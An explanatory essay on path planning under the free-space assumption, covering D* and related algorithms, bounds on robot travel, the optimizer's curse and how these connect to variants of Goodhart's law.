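# Planning on optimistic assumptions about unknown obstacles, and how it leads agents onto blocked routes

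## A plan that treats the unknown as open

Path planning is the problem of finding a good route from a start to a goal. Real planners seldom have a complete map. Likhachev and Stentz (2006), in *PPCP*, describe a ground robot that works from a satellite image, which leaves it unclear whether many places are passable. The robot has to assume something about those places before it can compute a route. A common choice is to treat every place as open until it is seen to be blocked, which roboticists call the free-space assumption.

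A planner that makes this assumption follows the shortest route that might be open and computes a new one whenever it finds a blockage. Eyerich, Keller and Helmert call this the optimistic policy in *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler's Problem*. In this problem, a driver has a correct road map but does not know which roads snow has closed, and can check a road only from one of its ends. They describe optimism as the usual approach. It is simple and fast, but it sometimes sends an agent most of the way along a route that turns out to be blocked.

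### Two roads

Suppose an agent can take either of two roads to a town. The direct road is 10 units long. Its last stretch is blocked with probability p, and the agent can discover this only after travelling 8 units. The ring road also leaves from the start, is 15 units long, and is always open.

Under the free-space assumption the direct road costs 10 and the ring road 15, so the agent takes the direct road. If the road is open, the agent pays 10. If it is blocked, the agent has gone 8, goes 8 back, and then travels the 15 it could have travelled in the first place, which makes 31. The average is

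(1 − p) × 10 + p × 31 = 10 + 21p.

The ring road costs 15 in any weather, so it is the better choice once p exceeds 5/21, or about 0.24. At p = 0.1, trying the direct road costs 12.1 on average, so the optimistic agent chooses correctly even though its estimate is 2.1 too low. The average rises to 20.5 at p = 0.5 and almost 31 at p = 0.99, about twice the cost of the ring road. The optimistic agent sets off down the direct road in all these cases because the estimate it minimises doesn't include p.

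A policy specifies what to do in each situation, including after bad news. "Take the direct road, and if it is blocked go back and use the ring road" is a policy, whereas "take the direct road" is only a route. The true expected cost of a policy is its average cost over the ways the unknown parts of the world could turn out, which is 10 + 21p here. (Eyerich and colleagues average only over outcomes in which some route to the goal exists, since otherwise every policy would have infinite expected cost. The ring road makes that restriction unnecessary here.) A proxy is a quantity that a planner optimises in place of the one that matters. The optimistic agent's proxy is route cost under favourable assumptions, which is 10.

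The commitment cost is what the agent spends on a route before learning that it is blocked, plus the cost of getting back. Here that is 16, and it depends entirely on where the blockage comes into view. If the agent discovers it at distance d, a blocked trip costs 2d + 15, and the average cost of trying the direct road first becomes

10 + p(2d + 5).

The ring road is then better once p exceeds 5/(2d + 5).

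| Blockage shows after | Cost if blocked | Average cost of trying the road first | Ring road better once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 + 5p | never |
| 2 | 19 | 10 + 9p | 0.56 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 + 15p | 0.33 |
| 8 | 31 | 10 + 21p | 0.24 |

At d = 0 the agent sees the state of the road before it moves, so optimism does no harm. The trip takes 10 on good days and 15 on bad ones, and no policy can do better. The 5p in that row is the average amount the snow adds, which even a perfectly informed traveller could not avoid. When d is greater than 0, the agent also incurs a commitment cost, which averages 2dp. With d = 8 and p = 0.5, the snow accounts for 2.5 of the 20.5 and the wasted trip for 8.

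The loss occurs only when the agent scores the unknown stretch favourably, its choice depends on that score, and it learns late that the road is blocked. An agent that scored the direct road at 10 + 21p would pick the right road at every p. If the ring road were only 9 long, the agent would take it despite its optimism about the direct road. The top row of the table shows the effect of learning about the blockage early.

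Optimism is also easier to justify when the alternatives are poor. With a ring road of 30 instead of 15, and the blockage still showing at 8, trying the direct road first is the better policy until p reaches 0.56.

Eyerich and colleagues draw a small map in which a road of length 20 leads from the start to a junction. From the junction, a guaranteed road of length 70 leads to the goal. A side road of length 40 leads to a link of length zero that connects to the goal but is almost certainly blocked. Treating the link as open gives an optimistic estimate of 60. The agent therefore drives to the junction, takes the side road, finds the link closed, comes back and takes the guaranteed road, for a total of 170. Under the best policy, it ignores the side road and travels 90.

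The number of possible openings along a route matters as well as its length. One of Likhachev and Stentz's maps has five uncertain cells, four of them on the robot's left. The policy with the least expected distance tries the left first, because four possible openings make it more likely that at least one is free. The extra openings make no difference under the free-space assumption, which treats every opening as certain.

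The same problem appears in simulations with more than a few roads. In *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility*, Lee and Ornik (2026) tested planners on a grid of raised plateaus with narrow corridors between them. Each critical corridor passage was blocked with probability one half. A planner that took the shortest path on its map and replanned at each blockage had an average path cost of 43.75 over 128 runs. Two planners that considered which places offer a wide view averaged 36.00 and 34.00. The planner that averaged 34.00 had that same cost on every run, as a traveller on the ring road always has a cost of 15.

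A planner can also correct the score directly. *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (Parimi, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of robots in settings such as warehouses, where a fallen pallet or a spill may close an aisle. The planner scores each uncertain step as its normal cost of 1 times the chance that it is open, plus the length of the way round times the chance that it is blocked. A step that is 90% likely to be open, with a way round of 21, therefore scores 0.9 + 2.1 = 3. This applies the arithmetic of the two roads to each step. Parimi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is still a proxy, because it includes only the local detour and not everything that might happen later. Their system had lower total travel cost than existing approaches on 96.3% of test instances. That improvement may come partly from another feature of the system, which uses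 each observed obstacle to revise the odds for places nearby.

### Reading the failure through Goodhart's law

In economics, the trouble with proxies is known as Goodhart's law. It comes from Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British monetary policy that first appeared in 1975. The original form says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) popularized the version "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *'Improving ratings'*, an essay on audit in British universities.

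*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. The two roads fit this definition fairly well. On a fully known map, estimates made under the free-space assumption are exact, so the route with the lowest estimate is the best one. Uncertain stretches weaken that link, and they affect some routes more than others. The ring road's estimate is exact, while the direct road's is too low by 21p. A planner that picks the lowest estimate therefore tends to favour routes whose estimates are too low, which are the routes with the most unseen ground.

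In other respects the fit is poor. Goodhart's own later work concerns people who react. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model agents who manipulate the data that a prediction rule will use. In the road case, the snow was either there or not before the agent chose, and the choice could not change that.

The optimistic agent measures the right thing, distance, but lacks a fact. If it is told at the start that the road is blocked, it takes the ring road. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses a different problem, proxies that leave out part of what we value, and mostly sets uncertainty aside. In one example, a university department maximises its publication count and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper. Telling the department that its papers are unoriginal changes nothing as long as it goes on maximising the count.

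"Goodhart-style" is an interpretation of this failure, not an established name for it. Planning researchers mostly call it optimism. The nearest established term in AI alignment theory is "Goodhart's Curse", which a LessWrong article of the same name explains as the tendency of an agent optimising a proxy to seek out the places where the proxy overstates the true value. According to the article, nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which this happens. For the two roads, the condition is easy to state. The proxy always overstates the value of the direct road, but it leads the agent to the wrong choice only when p exceeds 5/(2d + 5). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a similar line for AI training, between a "benign" regime, in which optimising the proxy remains useful, and a "strong" one, in which further optimisation makes the true outcome worse.

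### Three things called optimism

The word "optimism" has at least three meanings in this literature, and advice that is sound for one can be bad for another.

In the two-road example, optimism is a simplifying assumption. *FLAP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on drones that fly without a map, compares the optimistic principle (all unknown space is free) with a pessimistic one (all unknown space is occupied or dangerous). Either principle lets an agent plan as if the map were complete, which saves computation. *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain* (Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey, 2003) calls the technique assumption-based planning and points out that planning for every contingency is typically intractable. Each uncertain road can be known open, known closed or still unknown, so a map with 20 places and 50 uncertain roads allows up to 20 × 3^50 combinations of position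 and knowledge, more than 10^25. In Lee and Ornik's plateau test, the optimistic planner needed 2.5 milliseconds, and the planner with the lowest travel cost needed 11 seconds.

An optimistic figure is also sound as a lower bound. The harm comes from treating it as an estimate, so that "at least 10" is read as "about 10". Eyerich and colleagues prove that the figure never exceeds the expected cost of the best policy, because it takes the best case over weathers as well as over policies. *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) uses such a figure as a bound, adding the distance to an ambiguous obstacle, the cost of checking it, and the length of the shortest way on if every other ambiguous obstacle is passable.

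Selection can also produce optimism, even when no single estimate is biased. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday. The holiday that looks best is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so on average it turns out worse than expected. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It would affect a traveller who chose among twenty roads using a few patchy weather reports, even if the traveller gave every road an honest probability of being blocked. The free-space error, by contrast, always errs toward optimism and is present before the planner compares any routes.

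Finally, optimism can be a bonus for trying new things. UCT, one of the algorithms that Eyerich and colleagues test, plans by simulating many trips. At each fork in a simulated trip, it favours options that have led to short trips so far, and adds a bonus that is larger for options it has tried less often. For an option tried n times in N visits to the fork, the bonus is proportional to √(log N / n). After 100 visits, an option tried once gets a bonus about seven times as large as one tried 50 times. Running into a blocked road in a simulation takes computing time but no travel, so the planner can tolerate many wrong guesses.

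The bonus can also make sense on real roads if the agent will use what it learns. Suppose the same agent makes the trip every day and any blockage is permanent. At p = 0.5, trying the direct road on the first day adds an average of 5.5 to the trip compared with taking the ring road. It then saves an average of 2.5 on each later day, so the expected savings exceed the initial loss by the third day after the attempt. An agent that makes the trip only once has no later trips on which to recover the 5.5.

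## How robots plan as if unseen ground were free

D* (short for Dynamic A*) is the standard algorithm for implementing the optimistic policy on a robot. Stentz introduced it in *Optimal and Efficient Path Planning for Partially-Known Environments* (1994). A* is a common method for finding the shortest path on a fixed map, and D* updates that path as the map changes.

### The loop

D* divides the ground into a grid of cells and then works as follows:

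1. Mark every cell as open unless the map already shows an obstacle there.
2. Find the shortest path to the goal on this map.
3. Move along the path, scanning the cells within sensor range.
4. If the scan contradicts the map, correct the map and repair the path.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the robot reaches the goal or the map shows no path to it.

Koenig and Likhachev (2005), in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, show how a robot plans and replans on a small grid with lettered columns and numbered rows. Going to any of the eight neighbouring cells counts as one move. The robot starts at B1 and wants to reach E3. It treats every unseen cell as open, so its shortest path runs through C1 and D2 and takes 3 moves. The robot moves to C1 and sees that D2 is blocked. It then follows the new shortest path through D1 and E2, reaching the goal in 4 moves overall.

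The free-space assumption is attractive because it makes step 2 an ordinary shortest-path problem, which A* solves exactly. But the robot has to solve a new problem each time a sensor reading contradicts its assumptions, and on unfamiliar ground almost every reading can. While the planner computes, the robot must either stop or keep driving in what may be the wrong direction.

D* saves time by repairing the old solution. It stores for each cell an estimate of the distance to the goal and a pointer to the next cell on the way. *The D\* Algorithm for Real-Time Planning of Optimal Traverses* (Stentz, 1994) gives the example of a closed gate that the map shows as open. When the robot sees the gate, D* raises the estimates of the cells whose paths ran through it. The increase spreads until it meets cells that have another way to the goal. From there D* works back, lowering estimates and redirecting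 pointers, and stops once the robot has a correct path. It updates the remaining out-of-date estimates only if the robot later heads that way.

Koenig and Likhachev's own algorithm, D* Lite, does the same job more simply. For each cell, it keeps a stored distance to the goal and the distance implied by the neighbouring cells. The implied distance is the smallest sum of the length of a move to a neighbour and that neighbour's stored distance. A new obstacle makes the two values differ in the cells around it. The algorithm queues those cells and first processes the ones most likely to matter for the robot's path. D* Lite resets a stored distance to infinity if it is too low and lowers it to the implied value if it is too high. Each change can happen to a cell at most once per repair, so the repair always finishes. In one of their examples, the first unexpected obstacle changed the goal distances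 of only about 15% of the cells, and most of those were irrelevant to the robot's path.

Koenig and Likhachev timed the methods on 500 random 129 × 129 grids in which each cell had a 40% chance of being blocked. Planning for a whole trip took 7.29 milliseconds with the faster of two versions of A*, which replans from scratch each time, compared with 4.28 with D* and 2.82 with D* Lite. The advantage over A* is much greater on large maps. Stentz and Hebert (1994) reported in *A Complete Navigation System for Goal Acquisition in Unknown Environments* that D* replanned more than 200 times faster than A* on a map with a million cells.

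All these methods move the robot in the same way, so Koenig and Likhachev compared only their computing effort. Faster replanning gives the robot its new route sooner but doesn't make it any less likely to drive into a dead end. The word "optimal" in the titles of Stentz's papers means that every step of a traverse lies on a shortest path according to what the robot knows at that moment, with unseen ground counted as open. In one simulation by Stentz and Hebert, on a cluttered map of 450 × 450 cells, a robot that could see 15 cells around it made a traverse that was optimal by this definition but nearly twice as long as the best path on the complete map.

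### A 1,410-metre drive and the Mars rovers

Stentz and Hebert also tested D* on a real vehicle, a converted military truck with a laser rangefinder. The site, a slag heap near Pittsburgh, measured about 800 by 1,000 metres. The map started with every cell marked as open. Stentz and Hebert put the goal on an access road behind a large plateau so that the truck would have to backtrack.

The truck drove straight towards the goal and into a cul-de-sac. It went from side to side until its sensor had found the edges, then came out and turned back to try two apparent gaps in the surrounding bank. The rangefinder showed that the first was closed, and other obstacles blocked its way to the second. After passing through a patch of small trees, the truck entered another cul-de-sac, which was too tight to turn around in. The software could not yet drive in reverse, so a person backed the truck out.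 It then followed the edge of the plateau, found the access road and reached the goal after 1,410 metres. People took over the steering six times, three times to reverse and three to avoid water or mud that the rangefinder could hardly detect.

The truck could not have avoided the cul-de-sacs, because its sensor's field of view was too narrow to detect them from outside. D* did limit the damage by assigning five times the normal cost to any open cell within 8 metres of an obstacle, which raised the cost of routes through narrow unseen gaps between obstacles. In effect, this weakened the free-space assumption where it was most likely to be wrong. Without the added cost, Stentz and Hebert write, the truck would have had to circle the first cul-de-sac many more times before D* routed it elsewhere.

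In a second trial, the truck drove to the same goal three times and kept its map between drives. On the third drive, it used the map to line itself up to pass between two obstacles before its sensor was close enough to detect them.

NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004 with software that judged only the terrain nearby. This worked for isolated hazards but could fail where closely spaced rocks formed a long barrier. *Global Path Planning on-board the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Carsten, Rankin and colleagues, 2007) describes how engineers added Field D*, a version of D* that plans all the way to the goal. The rovers received it in the summer of 2006. A planner that only avoids nearby rocks has no basis for going back to try the other end of a barrier, whereas D* compares whole routes. For these rovers, D*'s optimism about unseen ground was a smaller problem than planning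 only around nearby terrain.

Software on the later rover Perseverance relies on a similar guess at a different stage. According to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020), it ranks candidate paths with a quick estimate, then runs a slow safety check on the best ones. If they all fail, it has to check lower-ranked paths. A wrong guess wastes computing time, but the rover has not yet driven anywhere.

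### Why the robot still arrives

Despite its detours, the optimistic policy reaches any reachable goal if the sensors are accurate and the robot can undo its moves. Koenig and Likhachev argue that each plan ends either at the goal or with the discovery of an obstacle that was missing from the map. The robot can discover each obstacle only once and the map is finite, so the discoveries must end.

The robot also never gives up while a route to the goal exists. It marks a cell as blocked only after seeing an obstacle there, so every open route stays on its map. If the robot can always leave a dead end the way it came in, a goal that was reachable at the start stays reachable.

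Both conditions can fail. Koenig (2002) warns in *Greedy On-Line Planning* that, without additional assumptions, planning methods of this kind may never achieve the goal. The truck is a mild example, since it could enter its second cul-de-sac but could not get out without help. Its sensor was not accurate either. Many cells changed between open and blocked from one reading to the next, so the truck could detect the same obstacle as new several times.

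### The first estimate plus the revisions

In *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods*, Mudgal, Tovey and Koenig (2004) bound how far D* can make a robot travel. Their first step is to express the length of an optimistic trip exactly in terms of the planner's own estimates.

Take a trip with two blockages. The robot starts at S, discovers the first blockage at A and the second at B, and then reaches the goal. Write e₁ for the estimated distance to the goal on the first map, e₂ for the estimate after the first blockage and e₃ for the estimate after the second. While the robot follows a shortest path, each unit it travels reduces the estimate by one unit. The first leg therefore has length e₁(S) − e₁(A), the second e₂(A) − e₂(B), and the last e₃(B). Adding them and regrouping gives

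distance travelled = e₁(S) + [e₂(A) − e₁(A)] + [e₃(B) − e₂(B)].

Each bracket is how much the estimate rises when the robot discovers a blockage. The same cancellation, called telescoping, works for any number of blockages, so the distance travelled equals the first estimate plus the sum of the revisions. No revision can be negative, because removing cells from a map never makes its shortest paths shorter.

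In the two-road example, the agent first estimates a trip of 10 units. After 8 units, with an estimated 2 left, it finds the road blocked. It now has to go back 8 units and travel 15 on the other road, so its estimate of the remaining distance rises by 21, from 2 to 23. Adding this increase to the first estimate gives the total length of the trip, 10 + 21 = 31 units, as before. On Koenig and Likhachev's grid, the first estimate is 3 moves. At C1, the estimate of the remaining distance rises from 2 to 3, so the trip takes 3 + 1 = 4 moves.

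The planner's first estimate is therefore lower than the true expected cost by the average total of its later revisions. An optimistic planner could in principle learn this amount by recording how much its estimates rose on past trips over similar ground.

### How long the trip can get

The identity lets us bound the longest possible trip by bounding the robot's revisions to its route. Each revision adds at most the length of a detour, because the robot can always go around the blocked cell and rejoin its old route. Mudgal and colleagues then count how many long detours a map can contain.

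The proof bounds the length of the trip by running it backwards and putting the blocked cells back one at a time. A cell that caused a long detour closes a long loop when it is put back. A flat map of n cells has room for only about 4n/w links that close loops of length w or more. Detours with lengths between w and 2w therefore add at most about 2w × 4n/w = 8n to the trip, whatever w is. Doubling w repeatedly covers every possible length in about log₂ n steps, so the total is at most a constant times n log n. If the map has links that cross each other, like roads with bridges and tunnels, more long loops fit, and the bound becomes a constant times n log² n.

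These results greatly improved on the previous upper bound of order n^1.5. For a million cells, n^1.5 is a billion, while n log₂ n is about 20 million.

Some maps come close to the limit. The count of loops suggests what they must look like, since each range of detour lengths has to contribute its full share. Imagine a corridor of 10,000 cells with side passages that all lead to the goal:

| Passage every | Length to the goal | Number of passages |
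|---|---|---|
| 10 cells | 5 | 1,001 |
| 100 cells | 20 | 101 |
| 1,000 cells | 150 | 11 |
| 10,000 cells (both ends) | 1,500 | 2 |

The robot starts at the left end and can see that a passage is blocked only when it stands at the entrance. Every passage is blocked except the 1,500-cell one at the left end. After each failure, the next 5-cell passage is 10 cells further on, so the robot expects to reach the goal in 15 cells that way, compared with 20 through the next shortest kind of passage. It therefore walks the whole corridor trying the 5-cell passages, walks back trying the 20-cell ones, and crosses again trying the 150-cell ones. At the right end it finds the 1,500-cell passage blocked and returns to where it began. By then it has walked 40,000 cells and still has 1,500 to go, which is all it would have walked with a complete map.

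The whole map has about 22,000 cells. Adding another kind of passage, rarer and longer than the rest, forces the robot to cross the corridor once more. Suppose there are k kinds, each k times rarer than the one before. The corridor then needs about k^k cells, and the side passages together add about as many. In a map of n cells built this way, k is close to log n / log log n. The robot crosses the corridor k times, so its trip length is on the order of n log n / log log n, the best known lower bound for D*.

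No real floor could have this layout, because the goal would have to be within 5 steps of places 10,000 cells apart. The first proof of the lower bound had a similar weakness. *Improved Analysis of D\** (Tovey, Greenberg and Koenig, 2003) removed it by showing that the bound is just as high on grids. *Bounds on the Travel Cost of a Mars Rover Prototype Search Heuristic* (Mudgal, Tovey and colleagues, 2005) gives the final version of both results. On a grid of n cells, the longest trip D* can produce is between order n log n / log log n and order n log n.

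### Giving up some optimism for a guarantee

A robot can avoid the worst of this by using depth-first search, which ignores where the goal seems to be. The robot follows each passage to its end, backs out and tries the next. It travels each link it uses at most once in each direction, so the trip is never longer than 2n. The optimistic policy cannot match this on every map. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (Koenig and Smirnov, 1997) showed that the policy is not worst-case optimal in general, although it has good guarantees on grids. Koenig and colleagues later found that its worst-case trips are longer than optimal by a factor of at least order log n / log log n.

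That factor grows very slowly, reaching only about 4.6 for a million cells with logarithms to base 2. In exchange, the optimistic robot heads for the goal. A robot doing depth-first search may explore most of an open field before finding a goal 20 metres from where it started, so few robot builders would choose that method.

Koenig and Smirnov offer a compromise for cases where a limit on the longest trip matters. Their algorithm, Basic-VECA, performs well on average and keeps its longest trip within a constant factor, chosen by the user, of the best possible. Because the guarantee covers only the longest trip, it doesn't help the user decide whether a particular doubtful route is worth trying.

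### Typical terrain

Mudgal, Tovey and Koenig wanted to know whether D* had travelled short distances in tests because it is a good method or because the test terrain was easy. Their bounds show that D* cannot perform disastrously on any map, wherever the obstacles are, but they are far too loose to predict the length of an ordinary trip. The slag heap, at one cell per square metre, has about 800,000 cells. The truck travelled 1,410 metres, which is less than 0.2% of the number of cells, even before any logarithmic factor is included. A trip several times as long would have been a serious failure for the truck but still far within the bound.

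The bounds also contain no probabilities. They apply equally to a map where blockages are rare and to one where nearly every gap is closed, so they cannot be used to determine whether another policy would have required less travel on average. Koenig and colleagues describe their bounds as only "a first step" towards explaining the good results on real robots.

*Map-Based Strategies for Robot Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Stentz, 1996) used simulation to compare robots that made optimistic, pessimistic and average-value assumptions about ground they had not seen. To represent typical terrain, the test maps were random fractal landscapes, which have rough and smooth areas at every scale, as natural terrain does. Average values taken over small regions worked best. Without such averages, the optimistic strategy led the robot to explore the environment, while the pessimistic one led it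 to refine paths it already had.

Koenig and Likhachev used similar terrain for some of their timings, and their cost scale shows how the three assumptions lead to different choices. Entering a cell cost between 5 and 14, depending on how rough it was. Suppose a shortcut crosses 10 unseen cells and all the costs are equally common. The optimistic robot estimates the shortcut's cost at 50, the average-value robot at 95 and the pessimistic robot at 140. If a known way round costs 80, only the optimistic robot takes the shortcut, which costs it 15 more on average. If the known way costs 120, only the pessimistic robot stays on it, at an average cost of 25 more than the shortcut. It doesn't learn that the shortcut is usually better because it never enters those cells.

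Averages over small regions probably did well because neighbouring cells in such terrain tend to be alike, so a local average is close to each cell's true value. An average is less informative about a gate. If an open gate takes 5 units to pass and a closed one forces a detour of 500 units, a figure halfway between is far from both.

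## Why the plan that looks best tends to disappoint

One of Stentz's simulated robots used average costs for unseen ground instead of the lowest possible ones. Even if those averages are correct, the optimizer's curse means that the robot's trips will, on average, cost more than it forecast. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it enough.

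### Fair estimates, biased choice

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which works for costs as follows. Write c for the true cost of a route and C for its estimate, which is right on average. Let r be the route with the lowest estimate and b the route that is truly cheapest. Then

c(r) − C(r) ≥ c(b) − C(r) ≥ c(b) − C(b).

The first step holds because no route is truly better than b, and the second because no route has a lower estimate than r. The estimates do not affect which route is b, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the amount by which the chosen route exceeds its estimate, therefore averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if b always has the lowest estimate.

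In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors. If three roads all take 60 minutes and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the lowest estimate averages 51.5 minutes, but the trip takes 60.

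The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing, but more and more slowly. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options.

It falls when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler tested this by spacing the three true values evenly. A mistake in their simulation made the published figures too low, and they gave the right ones in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The spacing here is in standard deviations of the error:

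| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | As first published | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

At a spacing of 1, a person who picks the best option almost three times out of four should still expect to be disappointed by more than half a standard deviation.

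Errors that several options share do less harm. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the better-looking option is overestimated by 5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. When two routes cross the same doubtful bridge, an error about the bridge makes both look better or both look worse, so it favours neither.

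A planner can choose well and still be disappointed. In the case of the three equal roads, no other choice would have been faster. Gelman (2026) makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* about decision trees, where a person takes the better-looking branch in each situation that might arise. The choices may be the best available, but the forecast for the whole tree is too high, and averaging over many situations doesn't remove the bias. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, has the same problem when it takes the highest of several noisy estimates.

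### Shrinking the estimates

When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the option with the highest estimate can also mean picking a worse option. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken 45 coins instead of 50. The same mistake happens in about 94% of draws, because at least one of the nine noisy labels exceeds 50.

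Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a belief about the true values held before seeing the estimates. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. A noisy estimate gets a small w and moves most of the way back to the prior mean.

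Suppose routes in a region take 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A planner estimates that one route takes 46 minutes, based on an old satellite image with a typical error of 20, and that another takes 50 minutes, based on a recent drive with a typical error of 5. The first estimate gets a weight of 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, and the second gets 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. The corrected estimates are 60 − 0.2 × 14 = 57.2 minutes and 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52 minutes, so the planner should take the second route. If both estimates had been equally noisy, the correction would have changed the forecasts but not the choice.

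If the prior is right, this correction removes the disappointment completely. A corrected estimate is the average true cost over all the cases in which the planner would have seen the same estimates. The planner bases its choice only on those estimates, so choosing adds no bias.

The result depends heavily on the prior where the evidence is weak. If the planner wrongly believed that routes in the region take 50 minutes on average, it would correct the two estimates to 49.2 and 50 minutes and choose the satellite route after all. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and proposes a method that doesn't need them. The traveller sets a time limit, works out how many typical errors each estimate could be off by before the trip exceeds the limit, and picks the route with the higher number. The choice then depends on the limit. With a limit of 70 minutes, the satellite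 route scores (70 − 46)/20 = 1.2 and the other route scores (70 − 50)/5 = 4, so the traveller picks the other route. With a limit of 51 minutes, the scores are 0.25 and 0.2, and the traveller picks the satellite route.

The free-space assumption is like a very bad prior. The planner has no observations of unseen ground, so its estimate there is just the initial assumption that everything is open.

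### A rebate for unseen ground

Suppose an optimistic planner has the right cost for every known segment of a route, while each unseen segment costs g more on average than it assumes. For a route with u unseen segments,

estimate = average true cost − g × u.

Choosing the lowest estimate therefore means choosing the lowest true cost after subtracting g for each unseen segment. With g = 2, a route that costs 115 on average and has ten unseen segments gets an estimate of 95, so the planner picks it over a fully mapped route that costs 100. Between two routes with the same average cost, the planner always picks the one with more unseen segments.

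Choosing the route with the lowest estimate adds to this bias. If five routes all cost 100 on average and have 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 unseen segments, then with g = 2 their estimates are 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. These estimates are 20 too low on average, but the planner picks the route with the estimate of 60, which is 40 too low. Half of that error comes from the optimistic assumption and half from the selection.

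Optimistic assumptions about unseen ground can make a route look better than it is, and comparing more routes can only increase the largest such error. On a grid, there are 184,756 shortest routes between two corners that are ten steps apart horizontally and ten vertically. Most of these routes overlap, so their errors are strongly correlated and do less harm than the same number of independent errors would. But a search that considers all of them will still find a route over unseen ground if that lowers the estimate.

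The two biases need different corrections. Assuming that unseen segments are of average difficulty removes the advantage they get from being assumed clear, but the optimizer's curse remains because the planner has to estimate those averages too. Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion would improve the forecasts but not change the ranking, so the least-known route would still come first.

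### Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds, which Manheim and Garrabrant later defined more formally. They do not discuss path planning, so matching the four kinds to blocked routes is an interpretation.

In a regressional effect, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The optimizer's curse is an example. The simple model of this effect treats the proxy as the goal plus random noise. The free-space error fits the definition, because the planner selects for the rebate g × u as well as for low cost. It doesn't fit the simple model, because the error is predictably larger where more ground is unseen.

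An extremal effect occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to conditions where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. This effect seems the closest match to blocked routes, because free-space estimates are exact on mapped ground but too low off the map, where the search for a lower estimate leads the planner. The match is imperfect because the relationship in the formal model changes when the proxy passes a certain value, whereas for routes it changes where the map ends. A route with a middling estimate can still cross unmapped ground.

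Causal effects arise when someone's own action changes the relationship. A company that uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Adversarial effects require another agent with different goals. Neither kind applies when snow closed the road before the traveller set out. A fleet could produce a causal effect if all its vehicles took the same short road and jammed it. Someone who knew how the vehicles choose routes could produce an adversarial effect by putting a roadblock at the far end of the shortest road.

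### When harder optimisation makes things worse

The four kinds describe mechanisms but not the amount of damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the damage by treating the proxy as the sum of the goal and an error, then examining what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the options with the highest proxy values. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the selected options but the goal keeps improving.

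The outcome depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Normal errors have light tails, so very large ones hardly ever occur, and an extremely good score usually reflects both real quality and luck. If the goal and the error are normal and independent, the fraction of each gain that is real is, on average, the weight w from the shrinkage formula. For routes estimated from the old satellite image, w is 20%. A traveller choosing among such routes should still take the best-looking one, but can expect only 20% of the apparent saving.

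Heavy-tailed errors are occasionally large enough to outweigh any differences in true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises without limit, the average true value of the options that reach it returns to the average of all options. Selection then achieves nothing in the limit, because the highest scores are almost entirely due to error. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value of the selected options instead grows without limit.

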